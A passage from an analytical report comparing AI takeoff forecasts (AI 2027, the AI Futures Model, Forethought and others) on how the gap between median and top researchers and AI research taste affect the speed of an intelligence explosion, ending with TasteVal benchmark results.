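The conversion also changes the simulation's starting speed. Forethought estimates that training efficiency, including gains from techniques applied after the main training, has recently doubled about every six months. It shortens the doubling time to three months when software is measured in parallel workers, because better AIs are worth more than the extra copies alone. With the median initial speedup of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days.

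Researcher quality does not affect the initial speedup. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, so the starting AI workforce has the same mix of skill as the human staff. A larger gap between median and top researchers would matter only as the AIs improved.

### Davidson's check against the AI 2027 survey

Davidson has checked this conversion against evidence about human researchers. The model's median settings imply that ten times the effective compute makes research about 4 times as fast. Each doubling of effective compute is worth two doublings of parallel workers, so a tenfold increase is worth 100 times as many workers. With the exponent of 0.3 given above, the speedup is 100^0.3, or about 4.

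For the comparison, Davidson needed to know how much faster top researchers are than median ones and how much effective compute an AI needs to cross that gap. He took the speed difference from AI 2027's survey and the compute figure from an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt.

Forethought reports Greenblatt's estimate of what a million times more effective compute would do for a workforce of AI researchers. There might be 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast, so a workforce of 30,000 AIs thinking at 30 times human speed would become 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. The new AIs would also be more capable. If the original AIs matched top human experts, the new ones would exceed those experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

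Combining this with the survey, Davidson found that ten times the effective compute makes research only 2.2 times as fast. That implies that each gap between a median and a top researcher corresponds to about a 200-fold increase in effective compute. Dividing Greenblatt's millionfold increase evenly among three gaps gives 100-fold per gap, which would mean that ten times the effective compute makes research 2.5 times as fast.

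Davidson's first answer was even lower, at 1.5. It used the survey-based figure of 2.5, which compares a company of top researchers with the actual company. A commenter in the online discussion of the model pointed out that the calculation needed 6.25, because an improving AI moves the whole workforce from one level to another. Davidson then corrected the figure.

The correction also removed a result that Davidson thought seemed wrong. At 1.5 per tenfold increase, doubling effective compute while running the same number of AIs would speed up research by 13%, less than the 23% from running twice as many of the old AIs. At 2.2, the better AIs would speed up research by 27%, slightly more than the extra copies.

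A gap remains between 2.2 and 4, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Davidson noted that in Greenblatt's estimate, some of the additional effective compute goes to more copies and faster thinking, and the 2.2 leaves those gains out. Forethought's formulas can be used to add them back.

| Gain from ten times the effective compute | Size | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
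| Better quality | 0.43 of the median-to-top gap | ×2.2 |
| More copies | ×3.2 | ×1.4 |
| Faster thinking | ×1.26 | ×1.12 |
| All three | – | ×3.5 |

Using the total of 3.5 instead of the model's 4 would lower r only from 1.2 to about 1.1. The commenter had also argued that 4 would fall within a reasonable 90% confidence interval around Davidson's result.

The agreement depends on using the survey's answer for research as a whole. For AIs beyond the best researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the survey's answer for experiment selection alone, which is 3.25. With that value, the three gains multiply to about 2.6 and r falls to about 0.8. Davidson's check therefore supports the model if top researchers' engineering skill stays valuable during takeoff, but otherwise suggests that the model gives quality too much weight.

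Greenblatt's figure is also an informal estimate, and both inputs describe the human range or a simple extension of it. Davidson suspects that returns may be higher beyond that range, because an AI more intelligent than anyone before it would be the first able to find many ideas. If so, surveys that compare median and top researchers would underestimate later gains.

### Whether parallel workers are a sensible unit

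The AI Futures Project prefers to measure researcher quality directly. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the number of parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". The project accepts that Forethought's adjustment for capability brings the two approaches closer, but it expects any software intelligence explosion (a self-sustaining acceleration through software alone) to come mainly from better research taste.

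One problem with measuring researcher quality in parallel workers is that the result, such as the 450 in the earlier example, depends on the exponent of 0.3, which nobody knows precisely. With an exponent of 0.4, matching the company of top researchers would take about 100 times as many median ones, and with 0.2 it would take about 9,500 times as many. In every case, the company of top researchers is 6.25 times as fast. Someone can try to estimate that speed difference, but would have little idea whether the right number of replacements was 100 or 9,500.

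Davidson defends the conversion by arguing that it only has to make sense for small steps. People may not be able to say how many average researchers equal a genius, but they can compare an average researcher with one who is slightly better. The model then repeats that step, and the equivalent number of workers is only an intermediate figure in the calculation. If one step makes progress 1.5 times as fast, converting that speedup into three workers and back again still gives 1.5.

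This works as long as the modeller starts with a difference in speed and uses the same exponent in both directions. Forethought instead starts with estimates of how many copies a better AI is worth, so an error in the exponent affects the result. Quadrupling the number of workers makes progress 1.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, but 1.3 times as fast with 0.2.

Taste has a similar weakness. In the AI Futures Model, a company with median taste can match one with four times the taste by completing four times as many experiments, even if the median company's researchers would never have thought of the best experiments. Each model requires some rate at which quality trades off against quantity.

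Taste is the better unit for a survey or test because it relates more directly to what people can observe. But choosing a unit doesn't settle what happens far above the human range. One reader objected to Davidson that, a few months into a takeoff, the best AIs might make advances in a month that no number of humans could make in that time. Davidson agreed that this was a large source of uncertainty. Both models handle it by assuming that each step up in quality multiplies progress by about as much as the last, at least until AI approaches some upper limit.

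### Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's *GATE* appear to have no setting for the gap between median and top researchers. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both track the share of research tasks that AI can do, and estimate how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. That share, along with the compute for running AIs and for experiments, then determines research input.

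*GATE* applies the same idea to work in general. Better AI can do a larger share of tasks, and more compute provides more "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do. These two effects take the place of researcher quality. If an AI gets better at a task it has already automated, the model can represent this only as more digital workers.

Suppose two AIs can both do every research task and cost the same to run, but one chooses experiments as well as a median researcher and the other as well as the best. A model that counts only tasks and workers predicts the same progress from both. In the AI Futures Model, a company that used the better AI for all its research would get about four times as much research effort from the same experiments.

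Researcher quality may still affect these forecasts indirectly, because the modeller has to decide how well an AI must do a task for it to count as automated. Matching the best researcher at choosing experiments presumably takes more effective compute than matching a median one, so a modeller who has the best researcher in mind should set a higher compute requirement for full automation. Full automation would then arrive later in the model, but research would be no faster once it did.

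The omission matters less for predicting when AI will automate research than for predicting what happens next. Once AI can do all the tasks, the automated share cannot rise further, and gains in quality may be the main source of faster progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that neither model's developers claim it handles this later period well. If AI's research taste keeps improving after full automation, both models will probably predict too slow a takeoff.

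### A return to capability of 0.15 to 0.3

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give quality a term of its own. They write the research labour that AIs supply as

effective AI labour = C^γ × K

where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers and C is their capability. The exponent γ (gamma) is the return to quality relative to quantity. Raising capability by 1% adds as much labour as raising the number of AI researchers by γ%. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3.

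These numbers depend on how capability, C, is measured. C is e raised to the power of an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so one extra point multiplies C by about 2.718. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, one point is worth as much as having 16% to 35% more AI researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By this formula, a company running the older model would need 11 to about 120 times as much compute to get the same research labour, though no amount would be enough for tasks that the older model cannot do at all.

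Cunningham and colleagues derive the estimate from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), a study of how far extra compute for running a model can make up for less compute in training it. The estimate contains no information about top and median humans. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the evidence is out of date and that their calculation divides results from two studies with different tasks and generations of AI. The exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 is also not comparable with a ratio such as 4, because it would change if Epoch AI rescaled its index.

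Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Each doubling of effective compute is then worth between one and two doublings of the number of AI workers. The table leaves out savings from AIs that are cheaper to run.

| Evidence | Doublings of parallel workers per doubling of effective compute |
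|---|---|
| Forethought, small machine-learning experiments | 1.2 |
| Forethought, human productivity studies | 2.0 |
| Forethought, chosen value | 1.5 |
| AI 2027 survey with Greenblatt's estimate | 1.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0–2.0 |

The estimates are surprisingly close, given how differently the forecasters describe quality. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but none of the evidence involves AIs that are better than the best human researchers. Some of the evidence may also overlap, since Forethought and Cunningham et al. both rely on experiments with AI models.

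*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also uses the number 0.15 a second time, with a different meaning. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index raised total research effort by more than about 15%. Total research effort also depends on human labour and experiments, so it rises by less than AI labour does. In their model, the rise per point is γ multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers.

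If γ is 0.3, that share would have to exceed about half of all research spending. If γ is 0.15, even 100% would not quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the share, so they also try a more direct estimate. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16-point rise since early 2025, that is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the return per point has been rising.

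Returns to quality could rise if better judgement made every experiment more useful. The formula has no separate term for this effect, because capability enters only as extra AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste among the things they still want to model, and Sherburn substitutes a measurement from TasteVal into their calculation.

### Quality as efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating researchers as interchangeable units. The standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

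Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much output AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute used to run it. The tasks are complements, so doing one extremely well cannot make up for being unable to do another. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

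Researcher quality falls under efficiency. If an AI starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as greater efficiency because the AI could already write code. This makes doing a task outstandingly well equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli acknowledges that the Radford objection therefore still applies within each task. If choosing research directions is one task, enough mediocre choices can still replace a brilliant one.

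To estimate whether efficiency improves fast enough, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research labour:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Both rates are in logarithmic units per year, and progress accelerates only if the result exceeds 1. The 0.86 comes from the growth in staff at AI companies. The 0.92 combines four estimates of how quickly AI developers have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. The most relevant one tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

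The model's definition of efficiency includes doing a task better, but the data measure only how much cheaper it has become to do a task equally well. An AI that chose experiments better than any human would raise efficiency in the model, but the falling price of a given exam score would not show this. Tadepalli compares the 1.07 with Forethought's r of 1.2, but the 1.2 includes a doubling for more capable AIs, so the two figures are less alike than they look.

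The missing quality gains could matter a lot, because efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Progress accelerates in 49% of all simulations. That share is 0% in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest and 85% in the fifth where it grows fastest. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as a probability, and says that the model leaves out acceleration driven by superhuman research taste. Including it would presumably raise the 49%.

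The capability estimate could err in the other direction. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert and assumes that AI automates the shorter ones first. He then uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete to estimate how quickly the automated share grows, and gets capability returns of 3.45, well above the required 1. But a top researcher may need only a few minutes to decide that an experiment is not worth running. That decision would rank as an easy task, even if AIs took years to learn to make it equally well.

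## Testing how much each forecast depends on the ratio

It is unclear from the surveys whether the best researcher at an AI company is worth three times the median one or six times, so it matters how much a forecast changes between those values. The models' formulas are simple enough to rerun by hand. Figures below without a forecaster's name are recalculations in which only the ratio changes.

### AI 2027's dates

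In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the ratio affects only how fast AIs get through the 19 years of human research between a SAR and a SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland start the uplift at 25 and end it at 25 times the square of the ratio. They interpolate exponentially, so each further year's worth of human research multiplies the uplift by the same factor. For a ratio of R, the calendar time in years is

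time = (19 / 25) × (1 − 1/R²) / (2 ln R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 3.25 gives 0.29 years, which agrees with the published 0.3.

The next step, from SIAR to ASI, depends more strongly on the ratio because AIs begin it with the SIAR's uplift, which already contains the ratio squared. In the forecast, the uplift grows eightfold during this step, slightly less than the tenfold rise between SAR and SIAR. The table keeps the logarithms of these two increases in the same proportion as in the forecast.

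| Ratio | SIAR's uplift | Years from SAR to SIAR | Years from SIAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3.25 (published) | 250 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 6.25 | 977 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Raising the ratio from 2 to 6.25 only halves the time from SAR to SIAR, but the total time from SAR to ASI falls from about 11 months to 3. Most of that difference comes from the last step, where the forecast's guesses are roughest.

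These figures keep the SAR's uplift at 25, but that number includes the square root of the survey's ratio of 6.25 as a factor. If the same ratio applies in both places, lowering it from 6.25 to 2 reduces the SAR's uplift to 14 and lengthens the step from SAR to SIAR from about two and a half months to almost nine. The forecast is then nearly twice as sensitive to the ratio as it appears from the table.

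The human-only times still affect the forecast far more than the ratio does. The published 80% range for the step from SAR to SIAR is 0.04 to 56 years, and none of that spread comes from the ratio, because the simulation keeps the uplifts fixed. The formula above reproduces the lower end of the range from the forecast's low estimate of 2.3 years of human work. But it gives only about 6 years for the high estimate of 380 years, so the simulation must differ from the formula in slow cases.

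### Whether AI 2027's progress speeds up

A lower ratio could do more than delay a date, because it could stop progress from accelerating. Kokotajlo and Lifland work out the returns to software research, r, from two of their estimates. Cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 for AIs to get from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, and the uplift grows about fivefold over the same distance. Growth by 1.5 is about 0.6 of a doubling, and fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. For any other ratio,

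r = log₂(ratio) / log₂(1.5)

The result is 4.5 for a ratio of 6.25, 2.9 for 3.25 and 1.7 for 2. It falls to 1, where progress stops accelerating, at a ratio of 1.5, because cumulative research also has to grow by a factor of 1.5 to cross the gap between the median researcher and the best. Progress accelerates only if the ratio is larger than that growth.

None of the survey evidence suggests a ratio as low as 1.5, so an error in the ratio alone seems unlikely to overturn AI 2027's prediction of acceleration. The prediction is more sensitive to an error in the other estimate, the time humans would need to cross the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider a case in which humans need ten years instead of five. Cumulative research then has to double, and the break-even ratio is 2. At the slow end of their 80% range, humans need 25 years, cumulative research grows 3.5-fold, and even a ratio of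 3.25 is too low for progress to accelerate.

Their distribution for this crossing time, which has a median of five years and a 90th percentile of 25, gives a rough probability of acceleration. A lognormal curve through those points puts it at about 71% for a ratio of 2, 88% for 3.25 and 97% for 6.25. Doubling the ratio from 3.25 therefore changes little, because most of the distribution is already well above break-even.

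### The condition for a taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Model has a much higher break-even ratio. To find it, suppose that AIs have taken over all research and that coding and compute stay fixed. Research effort is then proportional to AI taste. Let m be the number of times AI taste doubles when effective compute doubles. At fixed compute, effective compute grows only through software efficiency, S, so taste is proportional to S^m, and the equation for software progress becomes

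growth rate of S ∝ S^m × S^(−β) = S^(m − β)

Progress speeds up if m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

The AI Futures Project describes the strength of this feedback with a number it calls b, the length of each doubling of uplift relative to the one before. The value of b follows from how much research a doubling takes. Reaching a given level of software efficiency takes cumulative research proportional to S^β, and the uplift doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m). Each doubling of uplift therefore takes 2^(β/m) times as much research as the last, and AIs do that research twice as fast:

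b = 2^(β/m) / 2 = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the December 2025 version, the median case has β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. Each doubling of uplift takes 2.4 times as much research as the previous one, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.2 times as long. This matches the project's published figure.

The project defines a taste-only singularity as b below 1, which requires m to be greater than β. It notes that b cannot fall below 0.5 in its model. This follows from the formula, because each doubling of uplift takes at least as much research as the one before, however quickly taste improves, so doing that research twice as fast can at most halve the time.

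The value of b makes a large difference over several doublings. If the first doubling of uplift takes three months and b stays at 1.2, the next two take 3.6 and 4.3 months. If b stays at 0.7, they take 2.1 and 1.5 months, and the formula gives an infinite uplift after ten months. In practice, limits on intelligence would prevent this.

### Other ratios in the AI Futures Model

The ratio enters through m. With the December settings, effective compute has to double 7.6 times, or grow almost 200-fold, for AIs to go from the median researcher's taste to that of the 99.9th percentile. This distance is the same for any ratio, and taste grows by the whole ratio along the way, so

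m = log₂(ratio) / 7.6

Setting m equal to β gives a break-even ratio of about 5.3, compared with the model's 3.7. The last column of the table gives the time from SAR to SIAR relative to the time with a ratio of 3.7, assuming the human staff always start at the same pace and only taste improves.

| Ratio | m | Length of each uplift doubling relative to the last (b) | Time from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
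| 2 | 0.13 | 2.6 | ×3.7 |
| 3.25 | 0.22 | 1.3 | ×1.3 |
| 3.7 (published) | 0.25 | 1.2 | ×1 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.15 | ×0.86 |
| 5.3 | 0.315 | 1 | ×0.51 |
| 6.25 | 0.35 | 0.94 | ×0.38 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.82 | ×0.17 |
| 31 | 0.65 | 0.7 | ×0.04 |

The newer model is far more sensitive to the ratio than AI 2027 is. Raising the ratio from 2 to 6.25 makes the step from SAR to SIAR about ten times as fast in the newer model, but only two to four times as fast in AI 2027. The main reason is that most of the research in the newer model comes near the end of the step, when AI taste is approaching the cube of the ratio. Cumulative research has to grow almost 28-fold between SAR and SIAR in that model. In AI 2027 it has to grow only 2.25-fold, and AIs spend much of the calendar time near the start of the step, before their better taste has had much effect.

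The time to a SIAR falls smoothly as the ratio rises, including around the break-even value of 5.3. A ratio just above that value gives a singularity only in a technical sense. If the first doubling of uplift took three months with a ratio of 6.25, infinite uplift would be four years away. Whether the ratio is 5 or 5.5 matters much less than whether it is 3 or 6.

The last row of the table shows that the ratio would have to be 31 to match the b of 0.7 that the AI Futures Project calculates for AI 2027. No survey found a ratio close to that for researchers at one company. The 0.7 is a summary, since AI 2027 used an r of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. Matching the weaker feedback would take a ratio of 13, and matching the stronger would take about 100. A different opinion about human researchers therefore can't explain why the newer model predicts a slower takeoff. The newer model's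 ratio is higher than the 3.25 that AI 2027 used beyond the best human, and that difference alone would have made takeoff faster.

The gap between the median researcher and the best one explains the change. With β at 0.315, AI 2027's 1.5-fold growth in cumulative research would correspond to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute, while the newer model requires an almost 200-fold increase. This supports the project's view that the taste slope caused most of the change.

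The break-even ratio also depends on β. It would be 8.3 if β were 0.4 and 3.7 if β were 0.25, in which case the December ratio would be almost exactly enough. The project calls its estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find fairly aggressive, meaning favourable to a fast takeoff. A more cautious estimate would raise the break-even ratio.

### Results from the full simulations

Outcomes vary widely around the median case. With Eli Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project found a taste-only singularity in 38% of simulations and feedback at least as strong as AI 2027's in 17%. The latter share rose to 35% among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, partly because the project assumes that progress in coding and progress in taste are correlated.

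A fast takeoff can happen without a taste-only singularity. The model gives a 38% chance that the time from superhuman coder to ASI is as short as AI 2027's median (the match with the other 38% is a coincidence). That is more than twice the share of simulations with equally strong feedback from taste. The project's shallow investigation suggested that growing compute accounts for most of the difference. Coding automation also contributes somewhat.

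Epoch AI notes that the threshold of r = 1 assumes constant compute, and that with a growing stock of chips, research effort can rise faster than software efficiency. In the AI Futures Model, if taste is the only part of research that improves and m is below β, software efficiency eventually grows m / (β − m) times as fast as training compute. This multiple is 0.7 with a ratio of 2, nearly 4 with a ratio of 3.7, and 5 with a ratio of 4. The ratio therefore matters a great deal even in simulations that never reach the threshold, as long as the company can keep adding compute.

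In the project's own sensitivity analysis, the time from automated coder to ASI is very sensitive to the taste slope, and less so to the ratio. The ratio is one of six other settings that can push that time beyond six and a half years. The others include the effect of having a tenth of the experiment compute, the pace of research with unlimited coding labour, and how much taste an automated coder starts with.

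The slope comes first partly because m is more sensitive to it than to the ratio. Doubling the slope doubles m, but doubling the ratio from 3.7 to 7.4 raises m by only 53%, because m depends on the ratio's logarithm. To double m through the ratio alone, the best researcher would have to be worth almost 14 median ones. The plausible range for the slope is also wide, since estimating it requires predicting how AIs will improve at a skill they have only recently begun to acquire.

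### Why the ratio and the slope belong together

The settings that Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo chose by August 2026 are closer to the threshold than the December median, and some are past it. The table applies the December formula to these settings, with β fixed at 0.315 and the same conversion from years of progress to effective compute. It leaves out the training runs that the project added to the model in August.

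| Settings | Slope | Ratio | Break-even ratio at that slope | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 4.6 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.7 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.89 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same ratio and end up on opposite sides of the threshold. The model's break-even ratio depends on the slope, so a claim that the best researcher is worth four median ones is not enough to determine whether taste alone can sustain an acceleration.

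A modeller who changes the ratio also has to decide whether to change the slope. Suppose new evidence shows that the best researcher is worth 6.25 median ones instead of 3.7. If AIs still cross the human range with the same increase in effective compute, the slope stays at 2.1 standard deviations per year of 2025-pace progress. AI taste must then be growing faster than the modeller thought, and b falls from 1.2 to 0.94. But if the evidence is only about people, and the modeller already had a good estimate of how fast AI taste multiplies, that estimate should not change. The slope then has to fall to 1.5, and b stays at 1.2.

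In that second case, a higher ratio delays the SAR, because getting from the median to the top takes 40% more progress. Finding that the ratio among human researchers is higher can therefore make the forecast takeoff faster or slower, depending on what the modeller holds fixed.

The right choice depends on the source of the slope. Historical data on how long AIs took to cross the human range in other fields give some reason to hold the slope fixed. A test that scores AI taste as a multiple of an expert's, such as Sherburn's TasteVal, measures the growth of taste directly, so it constrains the product of the slope and the logarithm of the ratio. Anyone who fits the model to the test's results and then raises the ratio must lower the slope to keep the fit.

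Drawing the ratio and the slope independently can exaggerate the uncertainty. With ratios of 2 and 6.25 and slopes of 1.5 and 3, for example, the two low values give a b of 5.1 and the two high values give 0.78. Pairing a high value of one with a low value of the other gives 1.2 or 1.6, a much narrower range. If most of the evidence comes from tests of AI taste, these mixed pairings are more representative, and simulations that draw the two settings independently will produce too many very fast and very slow takeoffs.

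There is also an argument for some positive correlation. Research may be a field in which better judgement helps unusually much, for people and AIs alike, and in that case a high ratio would be a sign of fast growth in AI taste. But this is a reason to expect a high value of m, and a direct measurement of AI taste would already include this effect.

### Davidson's model

Forethought's model does not include the ratio, but Davidson's comparison with the AI 2027 survey could be used to add it. In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute makes research about 4 times as fast, whereas Davidson's survey-based estimate was 2.2 times.

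With 2.2 in place of 4, each doubling of effective compute is worth about 1.1 doublings of parallel workers instead of two. If the later adjustments to r shrink in proportion, the median of r falls from 1.2 to about 0.7. The table shows this case and two more moderate ones. Its second column gives the top-to-median ratio that would produce each speedup once copies and thinking speed are included.

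| Speedup from ten times the effective compute | Equivalent ratio | Median r | Chance that progress accelerates | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (model's default) | 8.5 | 1.2 | 58% | 6 months |
| 3.5 | 6.25 | 1.1 | 54% | 8 months |
| 2.6 | 3.25 | 0.8 | 42% | 12 months |
| 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 33% | 18 months |

The chance of acceleration is based on a log-uniform distribution for r, from a third of its median to three times its median, as in the original. The first row agrees with Forethought's published figure of about 60%. The last column comes from a single run with the median initial speedup of 8. In that run, three years of progress equals 12 doublings of effective compute, and r stays constant, whereas in the real simulation it falls gradually as software approaches its limits.

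The last row is too pessimistic as a test of the survey, because 2.2 leaves out the gains from more copies and faster thinking. That figure would be a fair total only if the best researcher were worth about twice the median one. The choice between 6.25 and 3.25 matters more, because the break-even ratio, about 5, lies between them.

That is close to the AI Futures Model's 5.3, partly because both assume a similar distance between a median and a top researcher. In Davidson's calculation, going from one to the other takes a 200-fold increase in effective compute, and the December settings of the AI Futures Model imply almost the same. Greenblatt's estimate relies on rank within a profession, while the AI Futures Project extrapolated from measures on which AIs have crossed the human range. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, although neither used direct measurements of research taste.

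The effect of r on the chance of a dramatic takeoff is harder to work out because it depends on the full simulation. In the main version, Forethought gives a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years do. It also tried a version in which AI help builds up gradually, with a median r of 1.7 and more room for software to improve. In that version, the chance of at least three years of progress barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of at least ten years rose to 32%.

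This suggests that r matters most for the extreme outcomes, as long as the median stays above 1. An initial speedup of 8 is already enough to fit several years of software progress into one, and a moderately higher r adds little to the chance of that. The version with a higher r also starts earlier and has more distant limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of r. Forethought's other variant, in which each new AI has to go through training again, hardly changed either figure.

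Doubling the initial speedup makes the whole takeoff twice as fast. Across Forethought's range of 2 to 32, the six months in the first row of the table become about two years at the low end and six or seven weeks at the high end. That 16-fold range is much wider than the threefold range from changing researcher quality, so better evidence about how much the first fully automated workforce would speed up research would narrow this forecast more than better evidence about the ratio.

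In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a higher r than Forethought does, arguing that Forethought's doubling of r to account for better capabilities is not enough. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years and still never play as well as the best chess programs. A saving of any size in the resources needed to reach Carlsen's level would not show how much better those programs are.

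Their objection is reasonable, but the survey cannot supply the missing amount. For researcher quality alone to produce an r of 4 in Forethought's model, the best researcher would have to be worth roughly 15,000 times as much as the median one. An r that high requires either much faster progress through the human range, as AI 2027 assumes, or gains beyond that range, which comparisons between people cannot measure. Forethought's rough estimate is a 20% chance that takeoff will be faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

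### The models compared

Above the break-even ratio in the table below, progress accelerates at fixed compute. The acceleration comes either from better researchers alone or from better researchers combined with Forethought's extra copies and faster thinking.

| Model | Ratio | Source | Break-even ratio | Effect of a different ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | 6.25 up to the SAR, 3.25 beyond it | Survey of eight friends | 1.5 | Raising the later ratio from 2 to 6.25 cuts the time from SAR to ASI from 11 months to 3 |
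| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 3.7 | Survey of 12 respondents | 5.3 | Raising it from 2 to 6.25 makes the step from SAR to SIAR ten times as fast, if only taste improves |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026, Lifland's settings | 4 | Raised after early results from a test of AI taste | 4.6 | Raising it to 4.6 would allow a taste-only singularity |
| Forethought | None; the default is equivalent to 8.5 | Machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity | About 5 | Using 6.25 gives an r of 1.1, and using 3.25 gives 0.8 |
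| Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* | None | – | – | No direct effect; a higher standard for automation would delay it |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None | Trade-off between compute for training and for running AIs | – | No direct effect; the return to capability takes the ratio's place |
| Tadepalli | None | – | – | No direct effect; the model leaves out acceleration from superhuman taste |

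## Checking the assumption against measured research taste

Until October 2026, forecasters had to judge AIs' research taste by opinion and analogy, much as they did for humans. Jaffe and Sherburn then published results from TasteVal, which measures how much compute an AI saves in reaching an expert's result. This is close to what the AI Futures Model means by research taste, so a modeller can use it without first estimating how much better the best humans are than the median.

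### How TasteVal works

TasteVal gives each researcher, whether a human expert or an AI, a fixed problem and 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The researcher describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Because all researchers use the same agent, differences in score should come from how they choose and interpret experiments, not from coding skill.

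Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions do not leak into training data, but they have published a similar, unused task. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool ten times that size in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text. All nine languages count equally, but the pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. To score well, the researcher has to work out how strictly to filter out spam and how many times to repeat text in the scarce languages.

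The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

To calculate an AI's compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn take the worse of the AI's and the expert's final scores and divide the compute the expert needed to reach it by the compute the AI needed. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with the experts directly, so they compare these models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result.

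### Large savings in compute, small gains in score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, giving each model six attempts at each task. The table shows some of the results. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's final score.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
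| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably has better taste than the best expert on tasks like these. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

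The two trends can differ because scores tend to level off during a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small improvement, an AI that is only slightly ahead at the 20-hour mark can save half the compute. Takeoff models need the compute saving, not the final score. But where scores have levelled off, a small difference in score produces a large difference in the multiplier. An AI model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one AI model.

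The result does not depend much on run length, since Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 with any budget from 10 to 40 hours. Leaving the coding to a separate agent does not seem to handicap the AIs. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 with the separate agent and 0.80 when it did both the research and the coding itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 final submissions by AIs for novelty. It found no component that was new to the research literature, either in those submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' final submissions contained no inventions either, and 72% of them combined existing methods. The test therefore gives no evidence that experts have an inventiveness that AIs lack. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something useful.

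### The spread between experts

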